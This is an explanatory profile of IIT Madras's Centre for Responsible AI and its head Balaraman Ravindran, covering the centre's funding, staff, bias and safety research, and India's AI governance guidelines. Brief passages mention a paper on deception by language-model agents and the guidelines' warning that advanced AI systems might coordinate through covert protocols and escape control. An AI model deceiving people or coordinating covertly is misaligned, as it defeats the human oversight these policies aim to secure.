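# Balaraman Ravindran and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras

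## How the centre was founded, who pays for it and who runs it

The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) is a research and policy centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a public engineering university in Chennai. The computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran has headed it since it opened in April 2023. Much of the outside interest in the centre is due to Ravindran, who chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines and joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI in 2026, as Careers360 reported in *IIT Madras appoints B Ravindran to UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Technology companies help fund the centre, and the governments he advises may regulate those companies.

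Responsible AI is work to make AI systems fair, explainable, accountable and safe in use. A hospital has a responsible AI problem if it wants to know why a model flagged one scan and not another, or whether the model does worse on women than on men. Ravindran also takes part in a related debate about more powerful systems, which uses two other terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent catastrophe of comparable scale. The announcements made when CeRAI opened dealt with responsible AI and did not mention frontier models or existential risk.

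### Ravindran's field and his posts

Ravindran took a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. His main field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results, without being shown the right answers. Training shifts the program towards actions that have earned higher scores, including scores that arrive many steps later. A program learning chess may be rewarded only at the end of the game, so the training method has to divide the credit for a win among the moves that led to it.

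Reinforcement learning raises safety problems. A program will pursue the reward it is trained on even if that reward is badly chosen, and trial and error is a poor way to learn when errors can injure people. Ravindran's projects at CeRAI include one on safe and explainable reinforcement learning. He also works on geometric deep learning, which applies neural networks to data such as social networks or molecules, where the links between items carry much of the information.

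CeRAI's *Balaraman Ravindran* page gives him four headships at IIT Madras:

- the Department of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, his academic home
- the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI (WSAI), which dates from 2024
- the Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI (RBCDSAI), a research centre that opened in 2017
- CeRAI itself

He is also a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society. His ties to industry are older than some of these posts. *GC REAIM Commissioner*, a biography from the Dutch think tank The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, lists about a dozen corporate laboratories he has worked with closely, including Google, Ericsson and Bosch. Google and Ericsson are also the two companies that joined CeRAI as platinum consortium members, its top tier of funders.

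### From proposal to opening

Google announced a US$1 million grant for the centre in 2022, before the centre was launched, according to Analytics India Magazine's *IIT Madras Launches Centre for Responsible AI, Promotes Ethical AI Practices*. Gokul S Krishnan, then a researcher working with Ravindran at RBCDSAI and now CeRAI's research director, helped him write the proposal. In *Research Scientist @ Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) Launched at IIT Madras* (2023), written on the day of the launch, Krishnan described himself as the centre's first employee.

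According to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, RBCDSAI launched CeRAI as its parent body, and the inauguration was on 27 April 2023. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state for electronics and information technology, opened the centre on the IIT Madras campus. The first workshop, "Responsible AI for India", was held on 15 May. The keynote speaker, Abhishek Singh, head of the state-owned Digital India Corporation, said the day's discussions would help the government develop its own framework, guidelines and policies for responsible AI.

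CeRAI began with three research themes: making AI understandable, safe AI, and AI and society. The first covers methods for explaining a model's output and for keeping a person involved while the model learns. Early projects applied such methods to financial technology, legal AI and the assessment of endoscopy procedures. Ravindran's remarks in the opening release from IIT Madras (2023) give some idea of the second theme. He wanted models to come with performance guarantees suited to their use, covering data integrity, privacy and robust decisions, and he called for research into risk models for each sector of the economy. In the same release, IIT Madras promised datasets, software toolkits, training programmes and patents as well as papers.

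The centre's largest ambition is to "become the standard body in the country to recommend guidelines and policies" that make AI systems more accountable, explainable and responsible. That wording was on the government portal in 2023 and is still on the centre's home page. None of the launch announcements mentions a legal mandate or any duty on the government to take the centre's advice. The opening release from IIT Madras mentioned only sector-specific recommendations for policymakers. What influence the centre has had on policy has come largely through the committees on which Ravindran sits.

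### The move under the Wadhwani School

CeRAI is now part of the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI (WSAI), which was set up after the centre opened. IIT Madras signed the agreement to create the school on 30 January 2024 with Sunil Wadhwani, an alumnus who co-founded the technology companies IGATE and Mastech Digital. IIT Madras (2024) put his gift at Rs 110 crore (1.1 billion rupees, then roughly US$13 million) and named Ravindran as the school's founding head. The signing was also the school's launch, to which Raman (2024) had invited the campus the day before. The school offers undergraduate and postgraduate degrees in data science and AI and, like CeRAI, aims to advise government on policy.

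IIT Madras does not seem to have announced a date for CeRAI's transfer, but other documents narrow it down. In April 2024, three months after the signing, CeRAI still listed its head as a professor in the computer science department. That September the centre co-hosted a four-day research workshop at Neemrana in Rajasthan with Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a British research network. In the event's brochure, published by RAi UK (2024), Ravindran signed the welcome as head of both WSAI and CeRAI, but the text beside it placed the centre "at IIT Madras" and did not mention the school. By 2025 the school's logo appeared at the top of CeRAI's web pages. In 2026 DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI's role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit* described CeRAI as a centre at WSAI. The centre probably became part of the school gradually during 2024 or early 2025, which would have required little formality because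 Ravindran ran both.

### The money

Google gave CeRAI a million dollars, the only contribution to the centre with a published figure. Google was the centre's first platinum member, and the company's country head, Sanjay Gupta, called the money a grant. Wadhwani's gift was about thirteen times as large, but it went to the school, and IIT Madras has not said how much of it, if any, reaches CeRAI.

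Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company, joined at the same tier on 25 September 2023 for five years, and CeRAI's *Ericsson* page still lists it as a platinum member. The joint announcement on Ericsson's site (Ericsson 2023) is the best public evidence of what a member gets. According to it, Ericsson's research arm would "support and participate in all research activities at CeRAI". The announcement gives no sum and does not specify who owns any resulting patents or whether sponsors see papers before publication. The last two points matter for a centre that counts patents among its goals.

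One of the four projects shown at the signing and described in the announcement was plainly useful to Ericsson, which sells network equipment. It concerned telecom networks in which an operator states goals and separate control programs adjust the network to meet them. These programs can conflict, and the researchers were using reinforcement learning to make them cooperate. The other three projects dealt with bias in language models for healthcare, public participation in the design of AI, and the interpretability of a common type of neural network, and none of them has an obvious telecom customer. CeRAI also lists one project as a collaboration with Google DeepMind, on how language models behave across languages when they design rewards.

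The Gates Foundation may well be a funder too, though this is less certain. CeRAI names it alongside Ravindran and his colleague Sudarsun Santhiappan on a project to evaluate AI systems that work with voice and language. But CeRAI's project entries also name universities and a publisher in this way, so the entry does not show whether the foundation pays.

Funders of this kind have seats on CeRAI's governing council. In April 2024 CeRAI listed what appears to have been a council of five. The director of IIT Madras chaired it, two of the institute's deans and the director of Google Research India were members, and the head of CeRAI was member-secretary. CeRAI's *Governing-Council* page from 2025 lists eight people. Five belong to IIT Madras or the centre: V. Kamakoti (the institute's director), the deans Manu Santhanam and Raghunathan Rengaswamy, Ravindran, and CeRAI's chief executive, Hemant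 Pande. The other three are Manish Gupta of Google; Kaushik Dey, who runs Ericsson's AI research in India according to WSAI's *Kaushik Dey* page; and Harish Iyer, a director at the Gates Foundation according to CeRAI's *Harish Iyer* page. Outside organisations with a stake in the research thus went from one seat in five to three in eight, still a minority. By 2026 WSAI's *Governing-Council* page had a single list of these eight and two others, which suggests that the school and the centre now share a council.

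CeRAI does not appear to publish its budget, its membership agreements, this council's powers or a conflict-of-interest policy. IIT Madras may have institute-wide rules on conflicts of interest, since Santhanam is dean for industrial consultancy and sponsored research. There is no public evidence that a sponsor has changed or blocked a result, but outsiders cannot check. Sponsor influence would matter more here than at an ordinary engineering laboratory because CeRAI recommends policy on products that two of its funders sell.

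Most of the organisations that CeRAI calls partners are collaborators, and no document shows them paying for membership. The opening release named six and gave five of them a task:

- Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade association: course material, training and toolkits
- Vidhi, a legal policy think tank: a framework for public participation in AI
- CMC Vellore, a teaching hospital: areas of shared interest, which the release left open
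- SICCI, a chamber of commerce in southern India: helping its members understand responsible AI
- TiE, a network of entrepreneurs: mentoring for start-ups

The sixth was RIS, a think tank of India's foreign ministry, for which the release gave no task.

### A "virtual" centre and its people

CeRAI calls itself a "virtual interdisciplinary research centre". It does not define "virtual", but judging by its staff list, the word appears to mean that the centre has no faculty of its own and uses professors who keep their posts in the institute's departments. In April 2024 it had five professors, four from computer science and one from humanities and social sciences. It also had nine outside fellows and eleven people on staff, student, fellowship or advisory terms, only one of them with the title of research scientist. Since then some of the professors, including Ravindran, have moved to the new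 data science and AI department. Chandrasekhar Lakshminarayanan, an assistant professor at the centre, is also in that department, according to CeRAI's page on him.

Two managers handle the business side. Pande, the chief executive, worked in industry for more than 25 years, including at Persistent Systems, KPIT and Siemens's research arm, and then ran the Indian branch of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. CeRAI's *Hemant Pande* page credits him with raising that body's income from industry, which may help explain why the centre wanted him. WSAI's *Hemant Pande* page still listed him as chief executive in July 2026. The chief operating officer, Sridhar R, holds the same job at RBCDSAI and WSAI. According to CeRAI's *Sridhar R* page, he oversees operations, finance, industry collaborations and fellowship programmes for all three,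 so the centre relies on an office it shares with its parent bodies to manage its accounts and sponsors.

Krishnan leads the research. According to CeRAI's *Gokul S Krishnan* page, he rose from senior research scientist to research director after completing a doctorate at the National Institute of Technology Karnataka and working as a guest researcher at NIST, the US standards agency. Most of his projects test language models for bias or try to make their explanations trustworthy, often in medicine. Santhiappan is research lead and also guest faculty in the data science and AI department. He worked in product development for two decades before taking the post. CeRAI's *Sudarsun Santhiappan* page lists him on the evaluation project that carries the Gates Foundation's name and on a chatbot for policy questions.

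Geetha Raju, the principal policy analyst, is the senior figure on the policy side. She trained as an engineer, has a doctorate from Anna University in Chennai, and has researched how to predict how much social media users disclose about themselves. CeRAI's *Geetha Raju* page adds that she has advised governments on AI strategy, in particular for the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. Omir Kumar, a policy analyst, has a degree in political science, according to CeRAI's *Omir Kumar* page, and has worked at PRS Legislative Research, which studies the work of India's parliament, and on the public policy team of the food delivery company Zomato. Chandrasekar Subramanian, a research advisor, did his doctorate under Ravindran and, according to CeRAI's *Chandrasekar Subramanian* page, has worked at Microsoft and McKinsey.

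Some people with jobs elsewhere also have roles at the centre. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, is honorary advisor, though CeRAI's *Yoshua Bengio* page does not describe the advice he gives. CeRAI's *Dean* page lists Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, as a member, probably of a separate advisory group, since he is not on the council. The associate fellows do more of the work. CeRAI's *Associate-Fellows* page listed thirteen people in 2025, four more than the year before. They include Anupam Guha, who studies AI and labour at IIT Bombay according to CeRAI's *Anupam Guha* page, and Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, who works with the centre on AI in healthcare.

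Some of these fellows write the centre's policy papers. One of them, Amlan Mohanty, is a technology lawyer who managed public policy for Google in India, including its AI portfolio, before becoming an independent consultant. CeRAI discloses this history on its *Amlan Mohanty* page. He has since written for CeRAI on voluntary self-regulation by AI companies, and the centre lists him with Ravindran as an author of India's AI governance guidelines.

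## What the centre has researched and published, 2023 to 2026

CeRAI's page on Ravindran lists 30 publications, the earliest dated 2024. Eleven are peer-reviewed papers, seven are reports or discussion papers, three are documents for government bodies, and nine are newspaper and magazine articles and interviews. The list is the best guide to what the centre has worked on, though it omits work that colleagues did without him, such as a report on app-managed gig workers that appears in CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*.

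Four of the eleven papers are about fairness, the most common subject. They cover Indian law, stereotypes, university advice and, in the project with Google DeepMind, differences between languages. Two more papers are about explaining AI in medicine, and two are about reinforcement learning. The other three are about emotion recognition, deception by language-model agents, and using language models to grade generated text. The paper on grading is due to appear at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing.

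Policy is more prominent among the 44 projects on the same page. CeRAI labels 21 of them policy research and 15 technical research, including two with both labels, and ten older projects have neither. The first policy reports were a pair from 2024 on public participation in developing and governing AI, a subject the centre had planned to work on from the start.

### Two studies of bias

Most tests of social bias in language models focus on Western concerns, mainly race and gender, and miss caste. In *IndiCASA*, Santhosh, Govind and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 2,575 English sentences about caste, gender, religion, disability and socioeconomic status in India. Of these, 1,390 express a stereotype and 1,185 reverse one. For example, a Dalit family, from the castes once called untouchable, lives in a cramped hut in one sentence and in a luxurious mansion in another. The team took sentences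 from an earlier Indian dataset, IndiBias, and had three language models write variations. Language experts removed duplicates and corrected errors, and social scientists then cut any sentence that was not a clear stereotype or reversal.

The team used the dataset to train an encoder, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar they are. Ordinary encoders treat "the Dalit family lived in a mansion" and the same sentence about Brahmins, the highest caste, as nearly identical because only one word differs. After training, the encoder's numbers for stereotypical sentences were closer to each other and further from those for sentences that reverse a stereotype.

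To test a language model, the researchers gave it IndiBias sentences with the social group blanked out and let it fill the gap freely. The encoder classified each completed sentence as a stereotype or a reversal. If p is the share of stereotypes, the bias score is 200 × |p − 0.5|. A model that produces equal numbers of stereotypes and reversals scores 0, and one that produces only stereotypes or only reversals scores 100.

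The seven models were Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, an 8B model from Mistral, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. (B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.) All of them leaned towards stereotypes overall, with p between 0.55 and 0.62. Scores for religion were low, from 1.2 to 8.6, and Santhosh and colleagues suggest that developers worldwide have paid more attention to religion. Scores for disability ran from 16.7 to 50.

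The disability result is weaker than it looks. Disability was the worst category for five of the seven models, and gender was worse for the other two. All but one of the disability figures are exact fractions of 24, which suggests that each score is based on about two dozen answers. If so, the best and worst models differ by four answers. Some scores in the paper's discussion also differ from those in its results table. For example, Phi-3.5-mini gets 50 for disability in the table and 35 in the discussion. The figures here come from the table, which fits the formula.

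*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) examined which master's programmes language models recommend to different students. The team invented 360 students, one for each combination of 40 nationalities, three genders (male, female and transgender) and three economic classes. Each student asked for three programmes with a good chance of admission. The team sent every request ten times to each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, for a total of 10,800 queries per version of the prompt.

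Between 52% and 80% of the suggested universities were in the United States or Britain. Poorer students got less prestigious suggestions. On a scale based on the QS world ranking, where 1 is the top university and 0 is rank 1,200 or below, Mistral's suggestions averaged 0.96 for rich students and 0.57 for poor ones. Llama's gap was smaller, with averages of 0.90 for rich students and 0.79 for poor ones. Women and transgender students got many suggestions in social policy even when the prompt said that they were studying engineering. Asking for universities within reach of home did not help much. Llama's average prestige score fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while its accessibility score rose only from 0.31 to 0.40.

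That accessibility score is a rough measure based on the distance between the capitals of the student's country and the university's, and it falls faster with distance for poorer students. Shailya and colleagues wanted a middle-class student to score between 0.2 and 0.6 at 6,000 to 8,000 kilometres, but their published constant gives 0.05 at 6,000. Their finding that India is "completely invisible" to all three models is slightly too strong, since Llama named about one in 46 of India's ranked universities. India still scored zero because the measure multiplies breadth by reputation, and Llama's choice scored zero for reputation.

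All the models in both studies date from 2023 to early 2025, and none has more than nine billion parameters. Their scores are poor evidence about the systems people use in December 2026. The sentences and student profiles should stay useful for longer, because both teams published their materials and anyone can run the tests on newer models.

### Learning from recordings of what to avoid

Some of the centre's work on technical safety replaces trial and error with imitation learning, in which a program copies recorded behaviour. Recordings of human drivers include people running red lights, and a program that copies everything will copy that too. Labelling a whole drive as bad, for instance because it ended in an accident, takes much less work than marking each dangerous moment by hand.

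Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, presented a method that needs only this cruder label. Suppose a company has 50 drives that it knows to be bad, because the driver ran a red light, and 200 unlabelled drives, half of them safe. The method then works as follows:

1. The program draws a group of drives at random from each pile. A group of four from the unlabelled pile contains at least one safe drive with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5)⁴, or about 94%. The researchers used groups of 128, which makes a safe drive practically certain.
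2. A neural network gives every moment of every drive (the situation plus the driver's action) a cost between 0 and 1. The program adds up the costs in each drive, counting later moments slightly less, and averages the totals over the group.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the bad group's score, B, exceeds the mixed group's score, M. The quantity it reduces is −log[eᴮ / (eᴮ + eᴹ)], which shrinks as the gap grows. Braking at a junction is common in both piles, so a higher cost for braking raises both scores and gains little. Running a red light is more common in the bad pile, so a higher cost there widens the gap.
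4. Each unlabelled drive gets a weight of e^(−cost/0.5). A drive with a total cost of 0.2 has a weight of 0.67, and one with a cost of 2 has a weight of 0.02.
5. The driving program learns by copying the unlabelled drives in proportion to their weights, so it mostly copies the safe ones.

In practice the cost network trains on excerpts of five or ten moments, which saves computing time. An excerpt from a bad drive may show nothing wrong, but the average cost over a large enough group of excerpts should still be higher for bad drives.

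The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks, using 50 bad and 200 unlabelled recordings for each. Three tasks had walking or swimming robots with a speed limit, and the other three had a small robot steering around hazards. In the table, lower scores are better, and zero means that a method was as safe as a reference method given the true costs and rewards.

| Task | SafeMIL | Best rival method |
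|---|---|---|
| Walker (speed limit) | 1.19 | 6.91 |
| Swimmer (speed limit) | 10.16 | 60.43 |
| Ant (speed limit) | 0.86 | 25.68 |
| Goal (hazards) | 5.61 | 10.33 |
| Circle (hazards) | 39.18 | 4.83 |
| Button (hazards) | −10.26 | −15.41 |

SafeMIL was clearly better on the speed-limit tasks and kept 87% to 99% of the reference method's reward. On Circle its cost was eight times that of the best rival. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best rival, which is the midpoint between the results on Goal and Walker.

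The unlabelled test data also contained no borderline cases, because the bad recordings came from the highest-cost quarter of the source data and the good ones from the lowest-cost quarter. A real fleet of cars would produce mostly borderline cases. The theory behind the method also assumes that all bad recordings are about equally bad, which would not hold for data that mixed fatal crashes with minor speeding.

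### Reporting AI incidents

The centre's policy papers have moved from voluntary measures towards compulsory ones. *Making AI Self-Regulation Work in India* (April 2025) set out a roadmap for industry self-regulation. Its first recommendation was to classify AI systems by risk, and one of its stated aims was to reduce the load on government agencies by "shifting compliance to industry-led initiatives". Six months later, *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) proposed a national system that would require many organisations to report harm.

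They define an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI component, or its departure from intended behaviour, leads directly or indirectly to harm. The definition covers nine kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss, damaged reputations, violated constitutional rights and threats to national security. A report should identify the event, the component at fault and the principle of responsible AI that it breached. If a welfare system wrongly removed a poor family from its list, the event would be the lost benefit, the component might be faulty data, and the principle would be fairness. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a "near miss", and an incident that kills someone is "serious".

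In that case the agency running the system would have to report, because the duty covers developers and deployers of high-risk public systems, as well as organisations that use AI in their daily work. The family could report too, and software would collect further cases from news articles, court documents and existing databases.

Reports would go to an ombudsman with a federated database, in which regional and sectoral bodies keep their own records and a central system can search them all. The ombudsman's staff would assess the report, publish a verified and anonymised account, and track the response until the case is resolved. Sector regulators could impose fines or shut a system down. The family could complain first to the agency and then to a national body.

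Raju and Ravindran propose, on the advice of experts they interviewed, that the database start by collecting incidents, then monitor them, and only later take on a regulatory role. They argue that India's existing cybersecurity reporting rules are too narrow, since a biased model can harm people without a security breach. A government report on AI governance had already called for an incident database. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar federated system for the United States, which would also include both mandatory and voluntary reports.

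The proposal's main problem is its breadth. Almost any office now uses AI, and the definition covers reputational damage, anxiety and misinformation. Applied literally, it could bring in so many trivial cases that serious ones are overlooked. The EU's AI Act, which Raju and Ravindran discuss, limits the comparable duty to serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The ombudsman's independence is also in doubt, because the paper places the incident board under the IndiaAI Mission, which promotes AI. Raju and Ravindran acknowledge that mandatory reporting with deadlines would need new legislation.

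### Frugal AI

In November 2026 Kamakoti, the director of IIT Madras, released the white paper "A Frugal AI Framework for India" at the centre's industry conclave on AI governance. According to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026), "frugal" means getting the most public value from the least computing power, energy and money. The researchers want India to rely less on large models and build smaller, specialised, multilingual ones that suit its public services and limited infrastructure. Outside the centre, Down To Earth's *The norm in global AI governance right now is performance and scale* presents the idea as an extension of India's low-cost, publicly owned digital systems.

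There is a good practical case for small language models, which Shaastra, the magazine of IIT Madras, defines as having up to about 40 billion parameters. The magazine points out that a sales chatbot does not need a model trained on the breadth of human knowledge. The price of each query has fallen, but running AI at scale is still expensive. Sunayana Sitaram of Microsoft Research India told Shaastra that a single large model may not handle India's cultural diversity well unless developers customise it. A clinic that needs answers about vaccination in Tamil might therefore do better with a small model that is strong in medicine and Tamil.

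The objection is that a country without frontier models stays dependent on those that have them. Small models are often derived from large ones. The IndiCASA team used American and Chinese models to write its sentences, and one of the models it tested was Meta's Llama with further training on the output of a larger Chinese model. If foreign developers stopped releasing such models, Indian researchers would lose the starting point for much of their work. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan give the commercial example of Sarvam, an Indian company with preferential access to government-supported chips. In 2026 it announced a service for running open models, several of them Chinese. They blame government policy more than the company, because India has backed selected firms without building the industry around them.

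But small models can also be developed in India. Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that an Indian company trained the Chariot-1 language and speech models from scratch in India, with efficiency and Indian languages among its aims. Ravindran wrote in 2025 that the government's call for Indian foundation models was a step in the right direction, so he does not seem to regard frugal AI as a substitute for them. Chariot-1 weakens the objection as it applies to models, but India's dependence on others for hardware is harder to remove. Experts at the Delhi roundtable described in Prokerala's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* included chips and cloud services among the vulnerabilities they mapped.

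### The share of work on frontier-model risks

Judging by titles and labels, only one of Ravindran's eleven peer-reviewed papers has a subject central to the debate about frontier models. That paper, on deception by language-model agents, appeared in 2025 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. None of the seven reports is mainly about such risks, though the incident framework touches on them. Its national security category includes AI that helps people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and its glossary mentions existential risks in the definition of safety.

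The project list has a similar balance. Of the 44 projects, only the deception project is clearly about frontier risks, though a policy project called "Responsible Agents" may overlap with them. The six projects that CeRAI labels "Safety & Robustness" cover training for government officials, power supply for data centres, the UN's dialogue on AI governance, a network for trustworthy AI in the Global South, the evaluation of voice and language tools, and the control of spacecraft. The deception project is listed under older labels.

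## Ravindran's part in Indian and international AI policy

Ravindran was a member of the FREE-AI committee (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence), which wrote a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank. The bank set up the committee in December 2024 and published the report on 13 August 2025 (Reserve Bank of India, *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework*, 2025). The report lists Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, as chair. The other members included executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft.

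The committee set out seven principles and 26 recommendations. It wanted banks and other financial firms to have an AI policy approved by their boards and to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. It also asked for a more tolerant approach to compliance for low-risk uses, partly so that AI could bring financial services to people who lack them. The recommendations bind a bank only if the Reserve Bank writes them into its rules. The committee's work affected national policy sooner, because four of its eight members, including Ravindran, later helped write India's AI governance guidelines and reused the seven principles there.

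### From the first draft to the national guidelines

Work on the national guidelines had started in November 2023, when the government formed an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser to develop a regulatory framework for AI. Ravindran headed the subcommittee that wrote the first draft, according to USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a summary from a US-India business forum. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads the government's AI policy, published the draft in January 2025. Its main institutional proposal was a permanent committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*. The consultation on the draft was due to close on 27 January but ran until 27 February, according to IndiaAI, and drew more than 2,500 submissions.

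In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new eleven-member committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final text. Two members came from the earlier subcommittee: Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, a government think tank, and Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, a group that promotes Indian software. The others from outside the civil service were the lawyers Rahul Matthan and Amlan Mohanty and the Microsoft researcher Kalika Bali. No member came from a digital rights group. The five officials included Abhishek Singh, who had been the keynote speaker at CeRAI's first workshop and was by then running the IndiaAI Mission.

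MeitY released the resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025. Both the guidelines and the government's announcement, the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), identify Ravindran as a professor at IIT Madras, not as the head of CeRAI. The chairmanship was thus his own appointment, but the centre's work did reach the committee. The guidelines cite two CeRAI papers, Mohanty's on self-regulation and the then-unpublished incident reporting framework by Ravindran and Geetha Raju. The committee recommended a federated incident database like the one in that framework, but it left out the framework's legal duty to report and wanted organisations to report voluntarily, without the threat of penalties.

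### Principles and institutions

The committee gave the seven principles, which it calls sutras, the same names as in the Reserve Bank report and widened them to cover every sector:

- Trust is the Foundation: people will not adopt AI at scale unless they trust the technology and the organisations behind it
- People First: humans should keep final control of AI systems as far as possible
- Innovation over Restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution
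- Fairness and Equity: developers should test systems for discrimination, including against marginalised communities
- Accountability: responsibility depends on what an organisation does, how risky it is and how careful it has been
- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, where this is technically feasible
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should detect anomalies early and use resources sparingly, with smaller models encouraged

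The preference for smaller models was also the theme of CeRAI's frugal AI paper a year later.

To carry out the guidelines, the committee proposed an AI Governance Group, a small permanent body of ministries and regulators under the Principal Scientific Adviser. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on new capabilities, risks and gaps in the law. The AI Safety Institute, which already existed under the IndiaAI Mission, would test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network of such institutes. It has a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a central office coordinates work done elsewhere. Each sector's regulator would remain responsible for enforcement, so the Reserve Bank, for example, would deal with a lender whose model discriminated.

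Companies would begin with voluntary measures such as codes of practice, technical standards and audits. The committee suggested rewarding participants with government certification, technical help or access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test new systems under relaxed rules. Companies would also publish transparency reports, while competitors and civil society would watch for broken promises. Regulators could later make some of these measures compulsory.

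The committee also favoured a techno-legal approach, which means building legal requirements into the technology itself. Its main example was the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system for sharing data using digital consent tokens. With DEPA, a hospital's software could block the release of a patient's records for AI training unless a token showed that the patient had agreed. The committee acknowledged that privacy tools can make a model perform worse, and that controlling the training data does little to govern how people use the finished model.

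### The case against a separate AI law

The committee wanted India to regulate uses of AI through existing sector regulators, without regulating the underlying technology. It argued that current laws cover many of the harms. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, and the data protection act of 2023 covers training on personal data without consent. The committee also thought new rules could burden an industry at an early stage. It therefore saw no need for a separate law "at this stage", but its long-term plan allows for new laws as risks and capabilities change.

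The committee noted that the data protection act was not yet in force, which weakened this reasoning. It also found gaps in older laws. It wanted a review of India's ban on tests to find out the sex of a foetus, because AI models that read scans could help people evade the ban. The Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. That protection did not seem to cover many systems that generate content themselves, so the committee asked for amendments.

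The committee supported a balanced copyright exception that would let developers mine text and data to train models. Google, which funds CeRAI, would gain from this, as would Indian start-ups that train their own models. There is no evidence that Google influenced the recommendation, and the committee noted that the EU, Japan, Singapore and Britain had adopted versions of the exception.

### Loss of control

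The committee listed loss of control over AI systems among six kinds of risk, alongside malicious use, bias, poor transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. It warned that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols and amplify security threats or disinformation. It mainly recommended that a person review or override AI outputs at critical decision points. It suggested circuit breakers to halt systems that act too fast for human review, such as those used in automated share trading. It also wanted regular testing and audit trails, especially in critical sectors.

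These measures suit an organisation that uses AI, such as a bank or a power company. They do less to address the risk that a developer's most capable model behaves dangerously before anyone outside the company has used it. The committee did not make any tests compulsory before release, and it advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary. It did recommend that India "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors, but its guidelines are non-binding, so a regulator would have to turn the advice into a rule.

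### The critics and Ravindran's reply

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected to the principle of "Innovation over Restraint" in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*. It argued that the principle makes deployment the default when regulators are uncertain, and that people who depend on the state could become test subjects for AI in welfare and policing. Failed biometric matches can already cut people off from food rations. The foundation wanted binding duties for high-risk uses, especially by government, and noted that the guidelines include no public register of algorithms or right to deal with a human.

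It also complained that the proposed institutions all fall under MeitY's administrative influence. This overstates MeitY's role in the AI Governance Group, whose chair would be the Principal Scientific Adviser and whose members would come from several ministries and regulators. But the broader criticism is fair, because the committee did not propose a statute to protect the independence of any of the three bodies.

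In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (2025), Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argued that if existing laws are adequate and the problem is unpredictable enforcement, the guidelines should explain how to fix it. Sinha found little in them about this beyond exhortation. Shefali Malhotra of Digital Futures Lab, whose founder is an associate fellow of CeRAI, was more open to the approach in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* and proposed judging it by whether citizens get tangible protection.

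Ravindran says that governance has to help people use AI as well as restrain it. When the guidelines came out, he said that the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because it did not want to seem to throttle adoption. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), an interview by Nidhi Singh for the think tank Carnegie India, he said that a country's AI policy must also deal with matters such as computing power and training. He added that techno-legal tools are not yet good enough to rely on, which is why the committee included self-regulation and incident reporting. Mohanty, speaking to the German broadcaster DW, contrasted the guidelines with the EU's AI Act and said that voluntary measures give developers more freedom to innovate.

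This is a reasonable argument for sparing small companies heavy paperwork, but a poor answer to the Internet Freedom Foundation's demand for obligations on the state. A public register of the algorithms used in welfare or policing would cost a start-up little or nothing, and it might increase public trust in the services that Ravindran wants to expand.

### What had taken effect by December 2026

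The guidelines are still advisory. The clearest binding change since their release is a set of rules on AI-generated content. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and require platforms to detect and label such content and restrict harmful examples. The committee deserves little credit for them, because MeitY was already consulting on a draft in November 2025, as the law firm AZB & Partners noted in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025). The firm suggested that the ministry wait for the expert group on content standards that the committee had just proposed.

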